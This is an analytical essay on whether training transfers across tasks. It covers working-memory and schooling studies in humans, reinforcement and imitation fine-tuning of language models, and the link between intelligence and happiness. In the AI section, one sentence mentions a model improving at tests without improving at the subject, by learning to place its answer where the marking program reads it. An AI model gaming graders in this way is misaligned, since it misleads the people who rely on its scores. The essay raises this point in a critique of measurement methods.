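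Thorndike and Woodworth explained these results with a theory of identical elements, which holds that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two share parts, such as looking for the letter s or moving the eyes along a line of a certain length. The theory resembles Thomson's model of the mind as many small elements, except that it is about learning. Its weakness is that nobody had listed the elements in advance, so researchers can explain almost any transfer afterwards by finding something the tasks have in common.

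The experiments involved very few people. Thorndike and Woodworth called them "rough" and warned against relying on any individual record. The tests measured how well people performed after practice, not how fast they could learn something new, so the practice might have helped people learn faster without the tests showing it.

### Memory training, chess, music and video games

Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, with an average effect size of 0.30. The effect was still 0.19 when they kept only studies with active controls and corrected for publication bias (successful studies are more likely to be published). This near transfer therefore seems to be real, although it was smaller in adults than in children.

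Far transfer fared much worse. These are the average effects on tests of reasoning, speed, language and other abilities unlike the trained one:

| Training | Before correction | Active controls only, corrected for publication bias | Samples with active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.02 | 12 |
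| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 | 27 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 | 25 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 | 4 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 | 17 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Games with physical exercise, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 | 8 |

The average effect falls from 0.12 to zero. For working-memory training, either correction alone removes most of the effect, with 0.04 left after correcting for publication bias and 0.03 after keeping only comparisons with active controls. The chess result rests on only three samples, and the result for video games in older adults rests on only four.

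The ten corrected averages also vary less than expected. Their standard deviation is only about 0.012, whereas chance alone would produce one of about 0.055. A likely reason is that Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero when their correction methods found no clear effect.

The average effect for working-memory training with active controls, before any correction for publication bias, is a better guide to the size of the effect. Across 70 samples, it was 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.07). Even 0.07 would be only about one IQ point.

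Other reviews mostly agree. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies in which training had an effect of about 0.8 on tasks very similar to the exercise, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on tests of verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. The theory of identical elements predicts this steady decline. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) found effects close to zero on far-transfer tests in 50 studies of one commercial programme. In older adults, *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* reports lasting gains in working memory but a very small and uncertain effect on reasoning.

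*Training Willpower* reports that four of sixteen meta-analyses found significant far transfer. But its definition of far transfer includes gains in closely related skills, such as resisting a habitual response after working memory training. Other researchers might well call that near transfer.

### What defenders of training say

In 2019 a group of 48 researchers argued that every training programme is different, so averaging them together could hide the ones that work. Gobet and Sala reply that if some kinds of training worked and others didn't, the results would vary more than chance predicts. The ten uncorrected averages scatter by about 0.036, less than the 0.048 or so that chance alone would produce. This is good evidence against large differences between kinds of training, such as music and video games. It is weaker evidence against a single good programme among many poor ones, because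 the studies are so small that chance could hide its effect.

Other defenders argue that some people benefit even if the average person doesn't, since those who improve most on the training exercise often improve most on a reasoning test as well. But this can happen without transfer. For example, someone who was tired during the first tests will probably do better on both the second time. Gobet and Sala add that if the average effect is zero and some people gain, others must be harmed, which seems unlikely. This is true if the average is exactly zero, but the data also fit an average of 0.03, which would allow one person in ten to gain 0.3 without anyone else getting worse.

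Researchers also disagree about whether active controls matter. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) combined 52 comparisons involving 3,737 people and found an effect of 0.18 on untrained working-memory tasks, with similar results for active and passive controls. That supports the defenders on near transfer. But Gobet and Sala also found that the type of control made little difference to near transfer, and that the effects disappeared on far-transfer tests.

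The defenders' strongest argument is that most training is too short and too narrow. Ten or twelve hours of a memory exercise may be no more likely to change a person's general capacity than ten hours of typing. In an experiment in Yugoslavia, the psychologist Radivoy Kvashchev gave school pupils three years of training in creative problem solving. *We Can Boost IQ* reanalyses the pupils' results on 28 tests and reports that far transfer (gains on tasks unlike those practised) was stronger at a later retest than when the training ended.

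However, several effects were significant only when the analysis treated every pupil as independent, not when it compared whole classes. Pupils in one class share teachers and classmates, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. *We Can Boost IQ* objects that there were too few classes to detect even strong effects. That is a fair point, but it means the experiment is inconclusive.

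### How much schooling raises IQ

School provides far more training than any experiment. Researchers can't randomly send some children home for a year, so they look for situations that come close. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 results from 615,812 people and found gains of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year. The studies used three kinds of comparison:

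| Comparison | Average gain per year | People | Average age at the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.23 | 107,204 | 10 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the school-leaving age | 2.06 | 456,963 | 48 |
| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of education | 1.20 | 51,645 | 63 |

Changes in the school-leaving age provide particularly good evidence. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between the 1950s and the 1970s, at different times in different places. An analysis of men's military test scores estimated the gain at 3.7 points per extra year of schooling. The men didn't choose when their area changed its rules, so the comparison is close to random assignment.

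The cutoff studies report the largest gains, but 38 of their 86 results came from tests of things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, where improvement doesn't show far transfer. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling also improved working memory and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* raises the possibility that pupils do better on such tests partly because school teaches useful strategies and test-taking skills.

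The smallest estimate, 1.20 points, may still be too high because it comes from comparing people with the same earlier test score, and test scores contain error. Suppose future university students have an average ability of 110 and everyone else 100, and an early test has a reliability of 0.9 within each group. Among people who score 105, the future students will have an average ability of 105.5 and the others 104.5. The students will therefore average a point higher on a later test even if university has no effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) makes a similar objection, and its estimate of the effect of higher education shrinks once the model accounts for test error.

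### Whether schooling's gain is general

An IQ score can rise without a rise in general capacity, because it combines results from several tests and only some of them need to improve. Ritchie and colleagues therefore looked at the tests separately. They studied 1,091 Scots who took ten tests at about age 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at age 11. The researchers compared three models of how schooling affected the later results, all of which took the childhood score into account. In the first, schooling affected the tests only through the general factor. In the second, it also affected two tests directly. In the third, it affected seven tests directly and had no effect on the general factor.

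The model without a general effect fitted best. It scored 53,496 on a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better, compared with 53,506 for the mixed model and 53,515 for the purely general one. These differences are fairly small, and the three models were almost identical on other measures of fit. When Ritchie and colleagues adjusted for childhood intelligence in another way, the model without a general effect scored less than 2 points better than the mixed one.

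The published correlations allow a simpler check. Among people with the same childhood score, years of schooling correlated at 0.16 with remembering stories and 0.08 with putting jumbled letters and numbers in order. If schooling raised only general ability, it should have helped more with the ordering test, which had a stronger average correlation with the other tests (0.43, compared with 0.35 for stories). Errors in the childhood test are unlikely to explain this result, because they would leave differences in general ability between people with more and less schooling, making a specific gain look general.

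So schooling probably improves some abilities more than others. But it had direct effects on seven of the ten tests, which is much broader than the gains from memory training. The people in the study were also about 70, so a general gain in their youth could have faded by then. A stronger study would give the same varied tests before and after a change in schooling.

### How weak transfer fits with a strong general factor

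The general factor describes differences between people. If training adds 0.5 to everyone's score on one test, the correlations between tests stay the same, because the differences between people don't change. A battery of tests can therefore have a strong general factor even if practice on one test never improves scores on the others.

Tasks could also share a common cause that practice doesn't change. Sharp eyesight helps with archery, reading road signs and spotting birds, but practising archery doesn't sharpen eyesight. In the Scottish study, the childhood test accounted for about half of the variance in the general factor almost sixty years later, which suggests that whatever the factor reflects is fairly stable.

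Weak far transfer is harder to reconcile with some versions of the other explanations. In Thomson's model, where each test uses half of the elements, improving all the elements of one test evenly enough to raise it by 0.8 would raise the others by 0.4. After memory training, distant tests rose by less than 0.1. The model could still fit this result if the training improves only a few elements that other tests rarely use. Mutualism also predicts some carry-over, but it might take months to appear, and Sala and colleagues left out follow-up tests because they found too few.

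The same results would occur if people had no general capacity and learned separate skills, so the results don't show that a stable common cause exists. A treatment that raised scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on the general factor would be much better evidence of a common cause. Neither memory training nor schooling has clearly had that effect.

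## Testing whether an AI model's gains on one task carry over to others

Transfer is easier to test in AI models than in people. A researcher can copy a model, train the copy only on mathematics, and then give both versions the same questions about law. The two versions were identical before the training, which is never true of a trained group and a control group of people. Unlike people, a model also doesn't improve by taking a test, because its parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again.

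Some difficulties of human experiments remain. Chance affects training, for example through the order of the problems, so a second run could give different scores. A model can also get better at taking tests without getting better at the subject, for example by learning to put its answer where the marking program reads it.

### Imitating answers and being rewarded for them

A base model has only learned to predict ordinary text. Developers train it further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked answers. The developer collects problems with written solutions and adjusts the parameters to reduce

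loss = −Σ log p(next piece of the solution, given the problem and the solution so far)

where Σ adds up over all the pieces of text in the solution. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to exactly the words the solution uses, so the model learns the writer's style along with the mathematics.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. A common version, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt as

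advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of 1.73 and each wrong one a score of −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

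Gains from this training don't always depend on accurate rewards. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which random or even wrong rewards improved models' mathematics, especially in the Qwen family of open models. The equivalent of an active control would therefore be a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training with random rewards. The experiments below mostly compare a trained model only with its untrained version, which can't separate the effect of accurate rewards from the effect of the training itself.

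### One model trained only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters, and trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions written by a larger model, after the researchers had removed those with wrong final answers. Another learned by reinforcement, with 16 attempts at each problem. These are their scores in per cent:

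| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mixed problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
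| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

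Huan and colleagues summarise the carry-over in a Transferability Index. For each benchmark they calculate

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

and then

index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics

An index of 100 means the model improved as much on the other tasks as on mathematics, in relative terms, and a negative index means it got worse on them. For the reinforcement-trained copy, the paper reports 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for non-reasoning tasks, which suggests most of the gain carried over to other reasoning.

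The published scores don't support so much transfer. They give an index of about 84 for other reasoning, slightly above the printed one, but nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, ACPBench. The score there rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, compared with 35% on GPQA Diamond, 37% on LiveCodeBench and 7% on HeadQA. Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15. Similarly, the non-reasoning index falls from 29 to about 5 without CoQA. The paper also gives the copy's average on the other reasoning benchmarks as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.

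The low starting score on ACPBench is probably due to marking. In the 2025 test, the base model may have given many correct answers in a form the marking didn't accept. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the same base model on the same benchmark in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) and got 54.3. After training on mathematics, their copy scored 66.1, close to the 65.4 that Huan and colleagues found. If we use 54.3 as the starting score, the index is about 14 even with ACPBench included.

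Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also make the index misleadingly large when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues trained another imitation copy on solutions written without the larger model's long reasoning. It learned much less mathematics, so its index for other reasoning is 741.5.

Measured in percentage points, the transfer looks more modest, and it was much smaller than the gain in mathematics. The reinforcement-trained copy gained an average of 26 points in mathematics, 9.5 on the three reasoning benchmarks other than ACPBench, and 4 on the three non-reasoning benchmarks other than CoQA. The imitation copy gained 22 points in mathematics and 1 on the same reasoning benchmarks, but lost 30 on the non-reasoning ones. The reinforcement-trained copy still improved on all twelve benchmarks, though barely on IFEval, and beat the imitation copy on eleven.

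### What imitation damages

The imitation copy may have scored lower partly because it lost the habit of answering in the required format. HaluEval requires a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. The copy scored 2.3%, so it must rarely have given a valid answer. It may still have been able to spot invented facts, but it would be of little use to someone who needed a yes or no.

Huan and colleagues also examined which words training had made more likely. When asked for a resignation email, the imitation copy ranked 158 pieces of its text differently from the base model, and many of them were words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The reinforcement-trained copy ranked 14 differently. This fits how the two methods work, since imitation trains a model to write like someone else, while reinforcement makes some of what the model already writes more likely.

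A comparison of published models seems to confirm the difference, but it is less controlled. All nine imitation-trained models that Huan and colleagues list have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six reinforcement-trained ones have a positive index. However, seven of the imitation-trained models started from models that already followed instructions, while all six reinforcement-trained ones started from base models, which had less of this skill to lose. Two models, one trained by each method, did start from the same base model and train on the same collection of problems in several subjects. The non-reasoning index was −57 for the imitation-trained model and 39 for the reinforcement-trained one, so the training method probably does matter.

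### Two models trained on the same problems

In October 2026 Cheng, Huang and colleagues published a similar experiment with two starting models. They used about 48,000 problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had built, and trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT by reinforcement. The table shows how some of the scores changed, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
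|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | +12 | +2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +41.8 | +26.3 |
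| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | −6.7 | −1.0 |

On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell. On two of those eight, at least one score changed by less than a point, but on the other six both changed by at least a point. Knowing what a model was trained on is therefore not enough to predict what else will improve.

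Gemma is a weak test of transfer, though, because its mathematics score improved by only 2 points, leaving little gain to carry over. Unlike Qwen, it had also already learned to follow instructions, so the two models differed in more than their family.

The Qwen results also qualify those of Huan and colleagues. With the same base model and nearly the same problems, reinforcement learning lowered 6 of the 14 scores, including IFEval and HaluEval, which had risen in 2025. Imitation again did more damage, lowering 10 scores for Qwen and all 14 for Gemma. But it also taught Qwen more mathematics, with the imitation-trained copy scoring 63.0 on AIME 2024 and the reinforcement-trained copy 33.1. A developer may therefore face a trade-off between improving a model in one subject and preserving its other abilities.

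### How a preferred strategy could help one task and harm another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating an answer as two steps. The model first picks a strategy and then carries it out:

chance of an answer = chance of the strategy × chance of the answer, given the strategy

Reinforcement makes the strategies that solve the training problems more likely. According to their mathematical model, the shift spreads to other questions. With one training problem, the rule is

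new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (chance on the training problem after training / chance before)^c

The symbol ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The exponent c measures how much the new question overlaps with the training problem in the model's internal representation, and nothing carries over if c is 0.

Suppose a model can either work step by step or answer at once, and training on a mathematics problem raises how often it works step by step on that problem from 50% to 90%. On a new question with c = 0.5, the model worked step by step 40% of the time before training. The factors are √(0.9/0.5), or 1.34, for working step by step and √(0.1/0.5), or 0.45, for answering at once. Multiplying the old probabilities by these factors and rescaling them to total 100% raises step-by-step work on the new question to 67%. If only step-by-step work can solve the question, and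 the model carries it out correctly, its success rate rises from 40% to 67%. If the question needs an immediate answer, its success rate falls from 60% to 33%.

In one of Qwen's failures on ToolUse, the prompt asked for facts about axolotls. The base model correctly made a single call to a tool that supplies them. The trained copy could still do the task and made the same call, but it failed to stop afterward. It invented further exchanges and repeated the call, so the marking program counted the answer as wrong.

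The account may also explain why models forget more when trained by imitation than by reinforcement. Reinforcement rewards every strategy that reaches the right answer, in proportion to how often the model already used it, while imitation strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. The teacher in this experiment was a Qwen model, so its strategies may have suited Qwen better than Gemma.

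To check whether training shifts strategies, the researchers collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before training and 16 more after, and had another language model label the strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three strategies before training but used binary search all 16 times afterward.

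About 13% of the trained copy's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers. The base model may also use some of these strategies, since one it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Comparing a second batch of the base model's answers with the first would show how often strategies are missed by chance.

The evidence that training narrows the choice of strategies is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of transfer. All 240 questions came from mathematics, science and programming benchmarks on which Qwen improved, and none came from the six on which it got worse. The researchers also did not measure c between the training problems and the benchmarks, so the theory can explain either a gain or a loss after the fact. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements had the same weakness.

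If the account is right, a model can score higher on many tasks without acquiring a new ability. The researchers gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each question before and after training. On AIME 2024, training raised its average success rate per attempt from 16% to 33%, but the number of questions it solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. On AIME 2025, that number rose from 23 to 25. Differences of two questions could easily be due to chance. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%, though even this gain could come from making a rare strategy more common.

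### Which subjects help one another

Mathematics and programming seem to help each other. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, without adding training steps, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam was 46.2 instead of 33.1. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that training a small model on mathematics improved its programming. The gains carried over less well to medicine, law and finance.

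Hu and colleagues first used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. However, eight of the models got worse even in their own subjects, and three lost more than 20 points outside them. Without those three, average accuracy outside the trained subjects rose by 1.3 points, although the median for all 18 models was a loss of about 2.5 points.

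They then trained copies of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single area (mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects). The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points outside it. Neither the mathematics copy nor the programming copy improved on the knowledge tasks. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects got better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge tasks, which a simple idea of transfer doesn't easily explain.

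Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning, and that poor transfer is inherent in this kind of training. The second conclusion goes too far, because when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, it improved by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant gains.

Some of the knowledge scores also seem to measure the form of the answer. Before it was trained on finance, one model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, where the only possible answers are yes, no and maybe. Random guessing would have scored about 33%.

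Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested more subjects with GURU, their collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do). For each subject, they trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects. They improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on that same subject, although the larger model showed some transfer to tables.

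Their explanation is that base models have already been trained on a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so almost any further training brings out what they have learned. They didn't measure how much of each subject was in that earlier training data. Training on other subjects also raised scores more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, even within mathematics.

In another of their experiments, training on harder mathematics problems raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 21.7, compared with 15.8 for ordinary problems. But the model then scored 73.1 on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming benchmark, compared with 82.3 after training on ordinary problems. A developer who tested only mathematics would have chosen the harder problems without seeing the lower programming score.

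The largest difference was on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of GURU, including such puzzles, scored 39.4. Three models that other groups trained from the same base, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1.0 or less. These low scores may not show a complete failure of transfer, because the test gives partial credit. If it counts correct cells, filling in a large grid at random should earn several per cent, so the other models probably seldom produced a usable grid.

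Training on a mixture of all six subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone. On two benchmarks outside the six, the smaller GURU model did slightly worse than its best rival, while the larger one did about as well as its best rival on one and 5.5 points better on the other. So at the smaller size, breadth came mostly from covering more subjects, as one would expect in Burnham's contingent world.

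The models' starting points may explain why Huan and colleagues found more transfer than Hu and colleagues. A base model can learn habits that help on nearly any test, such as working through a problem and stating the answer clearly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained had already learned to imitate the long reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it had probably picked up these habits. Researchers could test this explanation by first teaching a base model only how to set out its answers, then measuring how much training on mathematics adds.

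### What small open models cannot show

The models in these four studies have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the controlled experiments used at most tens of thousands of problems per subject. The studies can show that narrow training sometimes carries over and sometimes does harm, but not how much transfer to expect in the strongest commercial models, which may respond differently because of their size, the length of their training or the range of subjects it covered.

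The evidence is mixed on whether gains carry over more widely in larger models. They did so slightly more in the larger Qwen2.5 model than in the smaller one, but Hu and colleagues found that size increased gains in the trained subjects more than in other subjects. The effect of longer training is also unclear. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics run, the gap between trained and untrained subjects grew and then levelled off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues extended their training from 200 steps to 350 and could predict the later mathematics scores well from the earlier ones, but the programming and planning scores were less predictable.

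Meta reported that scores for its model Muse Spark rose steadily with more reinforcement learning. Those were scores on the training tasks, so they don't show whether the gains carried over to other tasks. Someone with access to such a model could run the same before-and-after comparison. But if its developer has already trained it on nearly everything with a checkable answer, the hardest part may be finding a subject left out of its training.

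## Testing whether intelligence extends to well-being in people

Well-being is a good test of the claim that general intelligence covers everything worth doing well, because many people have both taken an intelligence test and told researchers how happy they are. If the claim is true, people with higher scores should be more satisfied with their lives.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes Experimental History, argues that they don't, and that the reason lies in what the tests leave out.

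### Mastroianni's argument

In his explanation, Mastroianni distinguishes the well-defined problems in intelligence tests from poorly defined ones, such as how to live a life one likes. Because test scores barely predict whether people like their lives, he concludes that the two kinds require "completely different problem-solving skills" and that the general factor covers only the well-defined kind. He also uses the distinction to forecast the limits of AI.

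He lists four features of well-defined problems. The table applies them to two of his examples, finding the area of a trapezoid and getting one's child to stop crying.

| Feature | Area of a trapezoid | Crying child |
|---|---|---|
| Stable relationships between the variables | The formula never changes | Rocking works one night and fails the next |
| Agreement on whether there is a problem and whether someone has solved it | Anyone can check the answer | Parents disagree about when to step in, and a quiet child may still be upset |
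| Clear boundaries | Three lengths are enough | Hunger, a noise or a bad day at nursery could all matter |
| Repeatability | The same method works for the next trapezoid | What calmed the child at two may not work at four |

The distinction would explain why people who score well on one test tend to score well on others, and why their scores barely predict their happiness. Mastroianni thinks neither a single intelligence nor Gardner's eight intelligences can explain both findings.

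He also points to brilliant people who fail badly outside their field. Bobby Fischer, one of the greatest chess players ever, denied the Holocaust. But such cases show only that the two kinds of skill don't correlate perfectly. If they correlated at 0.5, roughly as strongly as mental tests do with one another, about 9% of people at the 99th percentile for well-defined problems would still be below average at poorly defined ones. Fischer is also famous partly because the contrast is so striking, and chess masters with ordinary opinions get less attention.

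### How happiness varies with test scores

Gonzalez-Mulé, Carter and Mount (2017), in *Are smarter people happier?*, combined earlier studies and found that general mental ability correlated at 0.11 with life satisfaction and 0.05 with job satisfaction. Ability accounts for about 1% of the variance in life satisfaction and 0.25% in job satisfaction. Of two people picked at random, the one with more ability would be more satisfied with life about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

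The figure for jobs may combine positive and negative effects that nearly cancel. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues tested a model in which more able people get more complex and better-paid jobs, which then satisfy them more. The data generally supported this model, but also showed an unexpected negative link between ability and job satisfaction after accounting for job complexity and pay. If better jobs added 0.15, say, and the direct link subtracted 0.10, the total would be 0.05. More able people might get more satisfying jobs but also be quicker to find any given job dull.

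*Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?* (Veenhoven and Choi, 2012) reviewed 23 studies of 15,827 people in ten countries and concluded that IQ and happiness were unrelated. The studies were too varied to average, so the review described their results one by one. Six of the studies measured ability first and happiness years later. Four found no happiness advantage for more able people. One found an advantage for verbal but not mathematical ability, and one found that managers who had scored high in their twenties were less happy in their forties. These results are weak evidence against a correlation as small as 0.11, because a study of 200 people would fail to detect it about two times in three.

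In a more recent study, *Is IQ related to happiness and life satisfaction?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found correlations closer to zero. The correlation between IQ and how happy people felt at that moment was −0.04 among 3,688 people. The correlation between IQ and life satisfaction was −0.001 among 674 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.07.

Mastroianni analyzed the General Social Survey himself. The survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972, includes a ten-word vocabulary test and asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Among 30,346 people, he found that those with higher test scores were very slightly less happy (r = −0.06). But Nikolaev and McGee (2016), in *Relative Verbal Intelligence and Happiness*, found a small positive correlation in the same survey. Reason (2016) reports that they used answers from 1972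 to 2012.

With so many people, chance can't explain the difference in sign. Nikolaev and McGee may have adjusted for characteristics that Mastroianni didn't. The survey also codes "very happy" as 1 and "not too happy" as 3, so anyone who correlates the raw codes gets the sign backwards, and Mastroianni doesn't mention whether he reversed them. Because the sign is in doubt, it would be unwise to build a theory on intelligent people being less happy, and the correlation is tiny either way.

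A correlation near zero can also hide a disadvantage for a small group. *The relationship between happiness and intelligent quotient* (2013) covers 6,870 adults in England, who took a reading test used to estimate verbal IQ. According to Dolan (2026), in *Is intelligence related to happiness?*, those in the lowest IQ range were the least happy, largely because they had lower incomes, worse health and more need of help with daily activities. If the lowest-scoring 5% of a population were half a standard deviation less happy than everyone else, and intelligence made no other difference, the correlation across the whole population would be only about 0.05.

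### Whether smarter nations are happier

Veenhoven and Choi found that intelligence and happiness were linked far more strongly across nations than across individuals. Average IQ correlated with average happiness at 0.60 across 143 nations. They took this to mean that people gain more from living among smart people than from being smart themselves. The correlation fell to 0.35 after they adjusted for purchasing power, and to 0.27 after they also adjusted for effective government and the rule of law. It was 0.17 among the 65 richer nations and 0.06 among 35 African ones.

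They regard prosperity and good government as partly the result of an intelligent population. If so, adjusting for these two factors removes some of the effect they were looking for. But prosperity also pays for the nutrition, health care and schooling that raise test scores, so it could produce both the high scores and the happiness.

The IQ figures are also unreliable. They come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who often relied on small or unrepresentative samples and used neighbouring countries' scores to estimate those of countries without data. Even good national averages couldn't show whether smarter people are happier than others in the same country, because intelligence and happiness could be correlated across countries without being correlated within any of them.

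### Mental disorders among Norwegian men

The data on mental disorders are much stronger. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) studied 272,351 Norwegian men born in the 1970s. Nearly all men of that generation took the army's tests of reasoning, arithmetic and vocabulary at about 18. The study linked their scores to the diagnoses that doctors, mostly general practitioners, recorded when the men were 36 to 40.

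The army gives scores from 1 to 9, and each step equals 7.5 IQ points. Among men with the lowest score, 30% had a diagnosis of a mental disorder, compared with 10% of those with the highest. The risk fell steadily as scores rose, and for the common disorders, men with the top score had the lowest risk. This counts against the idea that very high intelligence makes people prone to mental disorders, which rests partly on surveys of members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. People who choose to join Mensa may differ from others with the same scores.

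Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of a diagnosis by 0.84. The odds are the chance of having a diagnosis divided by the chance of not having one, so a risk of 30% means odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 0.84 eight times gives 0.11, or a risk of about 10%, which matches the figure for the top group.

Family background could explain part of this, so Nordmo and colleagues also compared brothers. After adjusting for education, each step up in score multiplied the odds by 0.90 between brothers. Among all the men, the figure was 0.88 after also adjusting for the parents' education and income. Shared family background therefore explains little of the link. If 0.90 were the true causal effect, going from the lowest score to the highest would cut the risk from 30% to about 16%. But brothers share only about half of their genetic variation, so genetic differences could still contribute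 to the link, and a disorder that began before the test could have lowered the score.

People without a diagnosis may still be living badly, and more able men may be less likely to see a doctor about their troubles. Still, the study shows that a weak link can matter. Test scores accounted for only about 2% of the variation in diagnoses by the study's measure, but the risk was three times as high at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Intelligence may protect people against some of the things that make life go badly while adding little to the satisfaction of those whose lives are going reasonably well.

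### When a low correlation would reveal a separate skill

A golfer's score depends mostly on her golf, so if intelligence didn't predict golf scores, we could conclude that golf takes a different skill. Satisfaction with life depends on many things besides skill. If test scores are linked to satisfaction only through skill at living, then

r(test, satisfaction) = r(test, skill at living) × r(skill at living, satisfaction)

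Suppose the correlation between test scores and satisfaction is 0.11. The correlation between test scores and skill at living then depends on how much of the variance in satisfaction is due to that skill:

| Variance in satisfaction due to skill at living | Implied correlation between test scores and the skill |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.16 |

If skill at living accounts for half of the differences in satisfaction, Mastroianni is right that this skill has little to do with what intelligence tests measure. If it accounts for 5%, it correlates with test scores about as strongly as one mental test does with another. A true correlation of zero between test scores and satisfaction would support his claim more strongly, but it could also arise if intelligence improved people's choices and lowered their satisfaction equally in some other way.

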